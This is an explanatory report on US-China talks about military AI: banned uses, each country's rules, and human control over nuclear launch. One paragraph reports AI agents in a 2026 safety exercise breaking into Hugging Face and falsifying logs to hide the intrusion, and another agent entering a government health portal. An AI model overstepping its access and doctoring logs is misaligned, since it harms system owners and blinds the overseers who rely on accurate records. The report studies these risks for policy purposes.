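# US-China cooperation on military AI: uses both sides might rule out, and shared testing and red teaming

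## Background: military AI and the talks between Washington and Beijing

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for weapons, intelligence, planning, command or support. The United States and China lead the world in AI, and both have nuclear weapons and are adding AI to their armed forces. Their governments have discussed the dangers of military AI since 2023, with long gaps between meetings. So far the talks have produced a few sentences about human control and a plan for a communication channel.

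Officials and outside experts have proposed two further steps. The first is for both countries to rule out particular uses, such as letting software launch nuclear weapons. A prohibited use here is one that a state has said it will not make, whether under its own rules or by agreement. The second is joint technical work on safety, which could include common practices for testing and evaluation (measuring whether a system works safely and as intended in the conditions where it will be used), red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm, to find its weaknesses) or model evaluations (repeatable tests that score what an AI model can do or how it behaves).

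### What armed forces use AI for

Military uses of AI include intelligence collection and analysis, decision support, targeting recommendations, command and control, autonomous movement and target acquisition, and routine administrative work, according to a 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks, an American magazine on defence and strategy. Cyber operations are another use.

In intelligence and targeting, militaries use AI mainly to sort through satellite and drone images. The software marks whatever resembles a launcher or a vehicle on a map, an analyst checks the marks, and some become proposed targets. The Maven Smart System, which the US military buys from Palantir, works roughly this way. Language models can also draft reports from such material, but the reports sometimes contain made-up information. In the spring of 2026, during the US operation against Iran, a false report of this kind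 almost led to war between Washington and Beijing, according to War on the Rocks.

A decision-support system informs or recommends a military decision but does not carry it out. Militaries are drawn to these systems for their speed. In *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, by the US government broadcaster VOA, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, said that China's People's Liberation Army has sought to use AI to speed up its decisions and so act faster than its adversaries.

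An autonomous vehicle finds its own way, but it is not necessarily an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated. In February 2025 the Chinese state arms maker Norinco presented the P60, a military vehicle with AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek, meant to carry out combat-support tasks on its own at 50 kilometres an hour.

In cyber operations, AI agents (programs that carry out many steps on a computer by themselves) can search a network for weaknesses and break in through them, even when nobody has told them to.

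### Why rivals would cooperate at all

During a safety exercise in July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with models from the American company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents falsified logs to try to hide the break-in. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health data portal. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room* recounts both cases. No government had ordered either break-in, but if agents like these got into a Chinese power grid, Washington might have to convince Beijing that it was not attacking. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, pointed out that it is unclear how either government would give the other that assurance.

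When a military system makes a mistake, the other side sees the effect but not the cause, and has to guess at the intent. If it guesses wrong and puts its forces on alert, the first side then has a real alert to respond to. AI can cause the first mistake, but it can also give leaders false warnings about what the rival is doing and skew the advice they get about how to respond. War on the Rocks cites research in which some large language models, including DeepSeek's, leaned towards nuclear options in simulated crises.

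Neither government gains from a war that starts through miscalculation, however much each wants to win the competition. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, China's government itself warned of "strategic miscalculation" and of conflicts escalating.

The shared interest has limits, because the speed that the armed forces hope to get from AI also makes accidents more likely. The case for cooperation also rests mostly on a plausible mechanism rather than on evidence. Liao, who wants clear limits, told VOA that concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or escalate a war are still lacking. The false report during the Iran operation would be a real near miss, if the account of it is right.

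### Confidence-building and arms control

Arms control limits the weapons that states may have or what they may do with them. It normally comes with verification, which means checking whether the other state is keeping its promise. A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step that makes a rival's conduct easier to understand without requiring any state to give up weapons. It usually has no enforcement.

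War on the Rocks describes the Cold War models for US-China cooperation on military AI. After the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, and the Americans used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 was meant to keep encounters between the two navies from turning into crises. In 1987 the two governments agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, and in 2013 they extended the centers' work to cyber crises.

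Such measures are easy to adopt and to abandon. In 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia announced that it would stop sharing information about its forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement last revised in 2011. Diplomats can also start to treat negotiation as an end in itself, counting meetings and losing sight of the military risk. Still, once a practice is established, a state that suddenly drops it gives its rival an early warning that the rival would not otherwise have had.

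Arms control for AI looks out of reach for now. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, and the great powers show little interest in another. Cheating on an AI treaty would also be hard to detect, because the same model can have both civilian and military uses. States do not want to disclose what their systems can do, and neither side yet knows how large an advantage it would be giving up. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times.

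Arms control and confidence-building measures overlap in practice. A promise never to let software launch a nuclear weapon restricts what a state does, as arms control would, but involves no inspectors, like a confidence-building measure. Most of the bans that Washington and Beijing might agree on combine the two in this way.

### The official talks, 2023 to 2026

President Joe Biden and Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed at a meeting in Woodside, California, in November 2023 to hold a government dialogue on AI. The first session took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The US side raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese side objected to US restrictions on China's AI industry. The two governments issued no joint statement and held no second session under Biden. Biden and Xi did affirm in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

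Donald Trump, back in office since January 2025, met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, the first of four meetings planned for that year. By September the two governments were discussing AI again. Shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where the Americans proposed a dialogue through which each side would notify the other of AI-related security incidents. China's commerce ministry called the New York talks the "first dialogue" on AI, according to the state-run Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). They were the first under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, whereas diplomats and security officials had handled the earlier Geneva session.

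The change in who leads the dialogue matters for military AI because the two officials now in charge run economic policy. Other people would have to carry out whatever they agree about weapons.

Trump and Xi then met in Washington. The White House published a fact sheet late on 25 September, which Berkowitz (2026) summarised for the news site Axios in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. According to the fact sheet, the two countries would create a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. They would also open a communication channel for incidents, though it was not clear what would count as an incident. The White House said they had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. China's foreign ministry described much the same outcome but wrote of a "China-US AI Dialogue". The Chinese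 account of the meeting also affirmed that AI "must be kept under human control".

None of this amounted to a treaty. Hours before the fact sheet came out, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. On 28 September, China's foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun welcomed further exchanges with Washington but said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

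The two militaries hold separate talks. At the September summit, the governments agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications and crisis prevention between their armed forces, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters. The memorandum was still unfinished in November, slowed by differing views inside the US administration, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

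It is less clear what to expect from the AI exchange due in November. Bessent said beforehand that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release. Others expected less. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic goal was to discuss how each country sees the risks.

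Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that month at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xi spoke of cooperating on AI while keeping it "under human control", according to CNA's *China warns US against imposing new tariffs* (2026). On 20 November, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement from the talks includes this understanding.

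The dialogue itself was separate from that meeting of leaders. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 gave its date as the 27th in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Caixin on 24 November, still described it as due that month. Neither government seems to have announced since then what the session produced, or even that it took place. The known result of November is therefore one oral understanding, which Bessent described on television.

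### The unofficial dialogue and its glossaries

The Brookings Institution and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing have run an unofficial dialogue on AI in national security since 2019, four years before Biden and Xi decided on an official one. Such talks, known as Track II, let experts, some of them former officials, try out ideas that a serving official could not put in writing.

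The two teams found that they had to clarify their terms before they could settle much else, so the American and Chinese experts each wrote a glossary. A single list would have forced them to bargain over every entry or choose wording vague enough for both sides, while separate lists show where they disagree. The American glossary, which the Brookings Institution (2024) first published in August 2024, gained nine terms in March 2025 and one more in January 2026. Its compilers drew on US government documents where they could, but they do not present the definitions as official.

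In everyday use, "human involvement" means only that a person takes part in a decision, and people disagree about how much that person must know and be able to change. The American glossary defines a stricter term, "meaningful human control", by three conditions. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful. The weapon's design and testing, together with the operators' training, must give them effective control. An officer who approves a machine's recommendation in ten seconds is involved in the decision, but it is doubtful that he knows enough to meet the second condition.

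The American experts and China's government define "autonomous weapon" very differently. The American experts define it as a system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and they expressly include weapons that an operator can override. China's government used a much narrower definition in a 2018 paper for United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons. Among the basic characteristics it listed were the absence of human intervention throughout the task, the impossibility of stopping the device once it has started, and an ability to learn beyond what humans expect. A drone that finds and attacks a radar by itself, while an operator can still call it off, is therefore an autonomous weapon under the American definition but not under the Chinese one. If both governments signed a ban on "autonomous weapons" and each applied its own definition,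 the drone would be illegal only in the United States.

The two sides also use the harmless-sounding phrase "strategic stability" differently. The American glossary defines it as a temporary condition in which neither side has a rational incentive to start using military force. Guo, the Chinese spokesperson, speaks of a "relationship of strategic stability" based on respect, fairness and reciprocity, which covers how the two countries treat each other generally. The Korea Times reported that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said Washington seeks strategic stability too, and in the same conversation insisted on a favourable balance of power in the Indo-Pacific.

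### Four questions for every proposal

Whether a proposal could survive between two governments that distrust each other depends on four things.

1. What advantage would each side give up? A promise costs nothing if neither side ever wanted the use in question. Such a promise is likely to hold, though it may change little. Where one side expects to gain far more from a use than the other does, the side with more to lose will refuse or cheat.

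2. Can both sides define the use or measure so that they sort the same systems the same way? The circling drone is the test. If the two governments put it in different boxes, each can keep its own reading of the promise and accuse the other of breaking it.

3. Could the other side see a breach? A satellite can photograph a missile silo. It cannot photograph the software in a command post, and an engineer can change that software an hour after an inspector leaves. Some breaches would show only in their effects, once the damage is done.

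4. What would the cooperation itself reveal? An inspector who learns how a system works also learns how to defeat it. Joint testing has the same problem in a sharper form, because a list of a system's failures is a list of targets. Advice on repairing a fault can also make the rival's weapon better.

The 1963 hotline was easy to agree on for four reasons: neither the United States nor the Soviet Union gave up a weapon for it, both knew what a hotline was, an unanswered message would have been obvious at once, and the line carried only what its users chose to send. A ban on AI in intelligence analysis would be difficult on all four counts. Both countries would lose tools they value, they could not agree where AI ends and ordinary software begins, outsiders could not see a violation, and any effective inspection would expose the secrets that the analysts work with.

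## Limits each country already sets on its own military AI

The United States and China should find it easiest to agree on limits that both already set for themselves, because neither would have to give anything up. Identifying those limits means comparing two very different sets of rules. The Pentagon publishes its main rules, though the Trump administration cancelled or reopened several of them in 2026. China's government has published principles for every country to follow, but almost nothing about what its own officers must do.

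### The American review of autonomous weapons

The central American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The department first issued it in November 2012 and replaced it with a new version on 25 January 2023. It covers partly and fully autonomous weapons, and one of its purposes is to make their failures rarer and less harmful.

The directive does not ban any class of weapon. News reports have often got this wrong, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. The directive requires senior officials to review autonomous weapons twice. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve an autonomous weapon before a military service begins formal development. They must approve it again before troops receive it, with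 the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research.

The service has to show these officials that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. If the weapon cannot finish the attack within the time and area the commander intended, it must break off or request instructions from an operator. Commanders must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Lawyers also review the weapon. In an urgent case, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review.

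The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that "human judgment" means a person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate on its own. A commander who believes that a stretch of coast holds only enemy radars could release a drone to hunt for them and take no further part in the attack. Having a "human in the loop" is a stricter requirement, which usually means that a person approves each strike. Yet a Defense Department official claimed in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, published in June 2026, that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop". The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had already pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the phrase does not appear in Pentagon policy. A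 Chinese diplomat who relied on the official's words would misunderstand the American rule.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons exempts some systems from senior review. The exemptions listed in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) are mostly defensive. They include operator-supervised systems that protect bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attack, such as a ship's gun that shoots at incoming missiles. The directive also excludes cyber weapons, one of the fastest-moving military uses of AI.

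It is unclear how much the review restrains anyone. CSIS called it "incredibly rigorous", but Human Rights Watch (2023) reported that no weapon was known to have gone through it as of 2019. The services may have built nothing that needed review, stayed within the exemptions, or held reviews in secret. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss individual weapons, and they were no more open when it published *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). China cannot see whether the Pentagon follows its published procedure.

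### The 2024 list of prohibited uses

The Biden administration came closer to a list of outright bans in October 2024, with the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). It accompanied National Security Memorandum 25, a presidential memorandum on AI. Several of the framework's prohibitions protected people's rights, such as a ban on tracking someone solely for exercising free speech.

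Three others dealt directly with military decisions. Agencies could not remove the human from the loop for actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. They could not rely on AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing of the system and oversight by trained staff. They also could not circulate intelligence reports based only on AI output without warning the reader. The last restriction would have applied to the kind of false report said to have nearly caused a clash during the Iran operation.

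Under the framework, military AI also had to comply with the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The United States launched the declaration in February 2023 and announced the final version that November. More than fifty states have endorsed it, but China has not. The declaration is not legally binding, but endorsing states undertake to test military AI throughout its life, review its legality, train the people who use it and have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses. They should also be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. An early draft included a commitment to human control over nuclear weapons, but the final text does not.

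### What still stands after 2026

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance". Trump did not name the framework, but it was the companion to Biden's memorandum, so its prohibitions almost certainly no longer apply.

The status of Directive 3000.09 is less clear. Trump ordered the Pentagon to issue an updated version within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. No new version seems to have been reported by early December, so the 2023 text may still be in force, though this is inferred only from the lack of reports. Lawyers writing on Mondaq thought the revision could radically change the American approach.

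Trump's memorandum does not mention the Political Declaration, and the United States does not appear to have withdrawn its endorsement. However, the framework's order that American forces comply with the declaration has lapsed.

The memorandum keeps some limits. It still requires military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", keeps commanders accountable, and tells officials to draw up standard testing methods. It also gave officials 90 days to write a new governance policy and a classified annex. The annex might contain a nuclear prohibition like the one from 2024, but a secret prohibition would not reassure China.

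The change of direction had begun in January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the Pentagon was to become an "'AI-first' warfighting force". Hegseth wanted the military to have new commercial models within weeks of their release, and contracts that let it use AI for any lawful purpose. The strategy left Directive 3000.09 in place, but it treated slow adoption as the greater danger, reversing the emphasis on oversight and monitoring in the Pentagon's 2021 guidance on responsible AI.

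Pentagon projects followed even the older guidance unevenly. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials responsible for ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the 2021 principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use. The Pentagon had authorised ten positions for the division that teaches staff about the principles, but only three were filled as of February. The sample was small, some projects were at an early stage, and most teams had taken at least first steps to follow the guidance. Still, the survey offers a rare view of practice inside the department, and it suggests that published American principles are not a reliable indication of what a given project does.

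Congress could make the rules harder to drop by writing them into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The bill would make the senior review a legal requirement, require that people be able to stop an autonomous weapon, and set up a record of failures and near misses. It would also bar AI from making any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not from choosing nuclear targets. The committee's Republican majority accepted this text, which is some evidence that the nuclear prohibition has support in both parties. But the House version was less detailed, and on 17 November Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) still described the bill's future as uncertain.

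### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, the private company that makes the Claude models, wanted its contract to bar the military from using them for fully autonomous weapons or the surveillance of Americans. Hegseth replied that the company had to allow any use that the Pentagon considered lawful, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026).

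On 27 February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then moved to label the company a supply-chain risk and to bar military contractors from working with it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The label is meant to protect national security systems from sabotage by foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued.

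The dispute was still unresolved in June, when Trump's memorandum made the Pentagon's view general policy. Officials must now ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block or disable an AI system that troops depend on. They must also end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against the policy, though temporary exceptions are allowed. Even if a court removed the label, Anthropic would still face that policy in any new contract.

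Both sides of the dispute have a case. An armed force can reasonably object to a supplier that might withdraw a tool in the middle of a war, and elected governments, not companies, normally decide how a country fights. Anthropic argued that "lawful" was too weak a limit for this technology. American policy permits fully autonomous weapons after review, so a promise to stay within the law did not rule out the use the company feared.

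The episode is discouraging for an agreement with China, because the Pentagon was not willing to give up fully autonomous weapons even in one company's contract. But it is limited evidence, since the Pentagon was refusing to give a private company a veto, and an agreement with Beijing would bind China too. The Pentagon might accept limits on those terms that it would not accept from a supplier.

### The new Autonomous Warfare Command

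On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters under a four-star officer. The United States has eleven combatant commands, and the newest, Space Command, was created in 2019, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). Hegseth wants cheaper weapons in larger numbers, a need the war in Ukraine has made clear.

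Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command's approved mission is to bring the services and industry together to build unmanned systems quickly and cheaply while "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy lose or spend more money than the drones cost. Planners aim for a first working capability by 1 October 2027.

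The command's name suggests more autonomy than its mission does. An unmanned aircraft can have a remote pilot who picks every target, and nothing made public about the command changes who decides to fire. The pressure for autonomy is more indirect. If the military buys drones by the thousand, it will not have a pilot for each, and an enemy will jam the radio links to those that do have one, so commanders will want drones that can find and attack targets alone. The Army already plans to speed up the fielding of "autonomous fires" by fiscal year 2028, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, and the White House asked for $53.6 billion for a programme called Drone Dominance. The United States therefore has more to lose from a broad ban on autonomous weapons than it did when the Pentagon wrote the 2023 directive.

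The command is still a plan. Vincent writes that Congress must authorise it, but according to the National Law Review, the president can create it himself and notify Congress, and only its special budget and purchasing powers may need legislation. In December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported that support in Congress was doubtful.

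### China's principles and the silence behind them

In December 2021, China's government set out its views on military AI in a position paper for a United Nations conference in Geneva. It called on all countries, and especially the major powers, not to seek absolute military advantage through AI or use it to start wars or pursue hegemony. It said that weapons should always stay under human control and that people should be able to halt them at any time. It also said that governments should manage military AI by category and level of risk, and should not use immature technology where it could do serious harm.

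Some of this is aimed at Washington, since "hegemony" is Beijing's usual word for American dominance. The passage on human control has more substance and, read literally, is stricter than Directive 3000.09. According to the Congressional Research Service, one attraction of lethal autonomous weapons is that they could operate where communications are weak or cut off. No operator could call them back in such places. The Pentagon could still approve such a weapon after review. China could field one without contradicting its own paper only if it read the passage loosely, and its narrow definition of the autonomous weapons it considers unacceptable suggests that it may.

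Later statements have repeated the principle without making it more precise. In February 2023 China endorsed a general call to action at an international summit on military AI in The Hague. That October Xi launched a Global AI Governance Initiative, which urged the major powers in particular to be prudent and responsible with military AI. China declined to endorse a more detailed document at the next summit, in Seoul in September 2024. Xi and Biden made their statement on human control over nuclear weapons two months later. In 2026 Xi and his foreign ministry were still speaking of "human control" without explaining what a commander would have to do to keep it.

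Outsiders know very little about binding rules inside the People's Liberation Army. China has published nothing comparable to Directive 3000.09, which identifies the officials who must approve an autonomous weapon, the tests it must pass and the exemptions. China is legally bound by the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that requires states to examine whether a new weapon would be lawful. The United States never ratified that protocol and reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. But China has not disclosed how its army carries out such reviews, or whether any has dealt with AI.

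China may well have internal rules on military AI. The Central Military Commission, the body through which the Communist Party commands the army, publishes few of its regulations in full. The party also insists on tight control over its forces, which would give it a reason to distrust a weapon that acts without orders, though this is a guess about its motives. The secrecy makes it harder for China to answer criticism. In his memorandum, Trump accuses America's competitors of using military AI with "little regard for appropriate human oversight". The memorandum contains no evidence for this, but China has published nothing that would refute it.

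### How much a unilateral rule is worth

The main objection to relying on such rules is that a government can easily drop them, which gives a rival little reason to restrain itself in return. The United States did this in 2026, when President Trump used one sentence to end a prohibition on automated nuclear launch that President Biden had issued in October 2024, less than twenty months earlier. Trump did not have to ask Congress or notify China.

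A country's rules also reveal its preferences, which change more slowly than the rules do. Directive 3000.09 has been in place since 2012, under three presidents from both parties, and in June Trump ordered an update rather than a repeal. The nuclear rule is no longer in force, but the preference behind it seems to remain. Trump complained that "undue bureaucracy" slowed the adoption of AI, but he did not argue that a machine should be able to launch a nuclear weapon. Within days, a Senate committee led by his own party had put that prohibition into its bill.

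This reply works best for rules that require the military to give up little. The directive may have lasted because it forbids nothing, and the nuclear prohibition keeps its support because hardly anyone in Washington wants the use it rules out. When a limit would have made the Pentagon give up something it wanted, as Anthropic's would have, the Pentagon fought it.

Published rules are also useful even if they do not last, because a rival can see them change. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai published an account of Trump's memorandum, *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), less than three weeks after he signed it. If China's Central Military Commission loosened its own rules, American researchers would have no text to compare. China could begin to correct that imbalance, without giving up any capability, by publishing a document that names who must approve an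 autonomous weapon.

The two governments' public rules clearly forbid the same use of AI in only one case, nuclear launch, and that shared limit comes from a joint statement. At the time, the United States had its own prohibition but China had published none, so a state can evidently accept a limit in talks before announcing one at home. Decision support and cyber attack are open mostly because neither government has said much about them. The obstacle to agreement on lethal autonomy is more serious, because the Pentagon has a procedure for approving weapons that China's principles, read literally, would exclude.

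The entry on American decision support relies partly on an unpublished targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report on the doctrine carried by NDTV, describes a planned move from systems in which a person initiates an action to systems in which AI initiates it while a person monitors. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

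| Use | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch | **Forbids**, by the 2024 joint statement on human control. The separate 2024 prohibition has almost certainly lapsed, and a new one is only a draft in the Senate. | **Forbids**, by the same joint statement. No internal rule is public. |
| Lethal autonomy | **Permits with review** under Directive 3000.09, with exemptions for some defensive systems. An update is due or overdue. | **Forbids in principle** weapons that people cannot control or halt. Whether the army reviews or bans any particular weapon is **unsaid**. |
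| Decision support | **Permits**, with general duties of testing and accountability. The 2024 limits on casualty estimates and AI-only intelligence reports have almost certainly lapsed. | **Unsaid**, apart from the general principle that people stay in control. |
| Cyber attack | **Unsaid** for AI in particular. Directive 3000.09 exempts cyber weapons. | **Unsaid** for AI in particular. The 2021 paper only opposes using AI to undermine other countries' sovereignty. |

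## Nuclear weapons: human control over the decision to launch

The United States and China share only one clear ban, on nuclear launch by AI, and it comes from a single sentence from November 2024. It keeps the leader's decision to launch under human control, but AI can affect a nuclear crisis well before the leader decides.

### The Lima statement

Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, two months before Trump, who had already won the American election, took office. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the presidents agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This sentence does not mention AI, but it is in a paragraph about AI and is followed by a statement that both leaders stressed the need to develop military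 AI prudently and responsibly.

China published two accounts on 17 November. The first, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has almost the same nuclear sentence but omits the one on military AI. The second, a spokesperson's summary titled *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), came less than four hours later and includes both. *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), from the state news agency Xinhua, makes the link to AI explicit, reporting that the leaders want human control "instead of AI" over the decision.

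In an analysis, the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, noted earlier reports that Washington had been pressing a reluctant China to agree. It suggested that this reluctance might explain why the sentence came late in the first Chinese account. The spokesperson's summary weakens that explanation, because it lists the sentence among the meeting's "common understandings".

China had declined to endorse the summit document in Seoul two months before. When a reporter asked what had changed, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, would not speak for Beijing. Unofficial talks between Brookings and Tsinghua may be part of the explanation. Colin Kahl, who led the American team, said in the Brookings Institution's *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025) that human control of launch decisions was one of the points the experts had agreed on. That does not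 prove that the experts persuaded their governments, but Chinese officials could at least know how the idea had been received in a less formal setting.

In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan called the statement the first of its kind by the two countries and said that "you need to start somewhere". He worried about the long-term danger of two nuclear powers with advanced AI being unable to agree on anything in this area, though he did not think anyone was about to give an AI control of nuclear weapons. He also said he had no assurance that Trump would keep to the statement.

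The two governments do not appear to have repeated the sentence jointly since then, though neither has renounced it. The Chinese account of the September 2026 summit said AI must stay under human control, which War on the Rocks took as an echo of Lima, but the line is about AI in general. On 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin declared in Shenzhen that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Ronald Reagan used those words in 1984, as Ozimek (2026) points out in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*. The three leaders also promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Neither report mentions a pledge on AI in nuclear forces. The understanding Bessent described after Shenzhen, on human involvement in major military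 operations, would presumably cover a nuclear launch, but he did not say so.

### Why this use came first

The idea predates Lima. In January 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended that the main powers affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons", according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

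Automated launch could appeal to a government that fears a surprise attack on its leaders, because a machine could strike back without them. China has more reason to consider this than the United States because it has far fewer nuclear weapons, although the Pentagon expects it to have about 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade. But a country can also protect its ability to retaliate by putting missiles on submarines and mobile launchers. If enough missiles survive an attack, whoever is left in charge can take time to decide whether to launch.

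In return for this modest benefit, each leader would be giving a machine his most dangerous power. Xi heads a party that insists on tight control over its army, and American politicians of both parties want the president to decide whether to launch. A mistaken launch by either country would be a catastrophe for both. Each government therefore gains from the other's restraint and gives up very little in return. This made the sentence easy to agree on, but it also means the sentence probably did not stop anything either military was planning.

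### From the sensor to the launch

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of sensors, communications, people and procedures through which a country orders, carries out or withholds the use of nuclear weapons. A launch in response to a warning would pass through roughly six steps. The table omits much, and the details differ between countries.

| Step | What happens | What AI might do | Does the Lima sentence cover it? |
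|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, and radars track the missile. | Pick out a faint signal from background noise. | No |
| Warning assessment | Officers compare the signals and judge whether an attack has begun. | Estimate what the objects are and where they will land. | No |
| Advice | Commanders brief the leader and present possible responses. | Draft the options and predict the enemy's reaction. | No |
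| Decision | The leader orders a strike or holds back. | Choose whether to strike. | **Yes** |
| Transmission | Staff send a coded order, and crews check that it is genuine. | Route the message around damaged links or check the code. | Unclear |
| Execution | Crews launch the weapons. | Carry out the launch or adjust the target. | Unclear |

The statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, so it is unclear whether it also covers the last two steps, which follow that decision. If a computer sent a launch order that no person had given, that would plainly violate the statement. But if a president ordered a strike on one naval base and the software added a second target to the message, a person would have decided to use nuclear weapons, but not on the second target. Washington and Beijing could reasonably disagree about whether this violated the statement.

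France and the United Kingdom use broader wording. Their policy is to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use. "Informing" covers the warning and advice that come before the decision, and "executing" covers the transmission of the order and the launch. The framework that Biden issued in October 2024 also covered actions critical to the president's decision, so the United States had set itself a broader limit than the one it agreed on with China a month later. That framework has almost certainly lapsed since.

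### A false warning with a human in control

Suppose American and Chinese forces are in a standoff near Taiwan, and China launches several medium-range missiles in an exercise. An American AI program that combines satellite and radar data miscalculates their course and reports an attack on the United States.

A land-based missile from China would take about half an hour to arrive. The officers on duty spend the first few minutes looking for a reason to doubt the warning and find none. A second display shows the same attack, but it draws on the same program. A general tells the president that the program has been accurate on 99.9 percent of days. Planning software lists first the options that would use American missiles before the Chinese ones could destroy them. The president has perhaps ten minutes to choose. He orders a strike, the crews confirm that the order is genuine, and they launch.

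In this scenario, the United States starts a nuclear war over an exercise without breaching the Lima statement, because a person makes the decision to launch.

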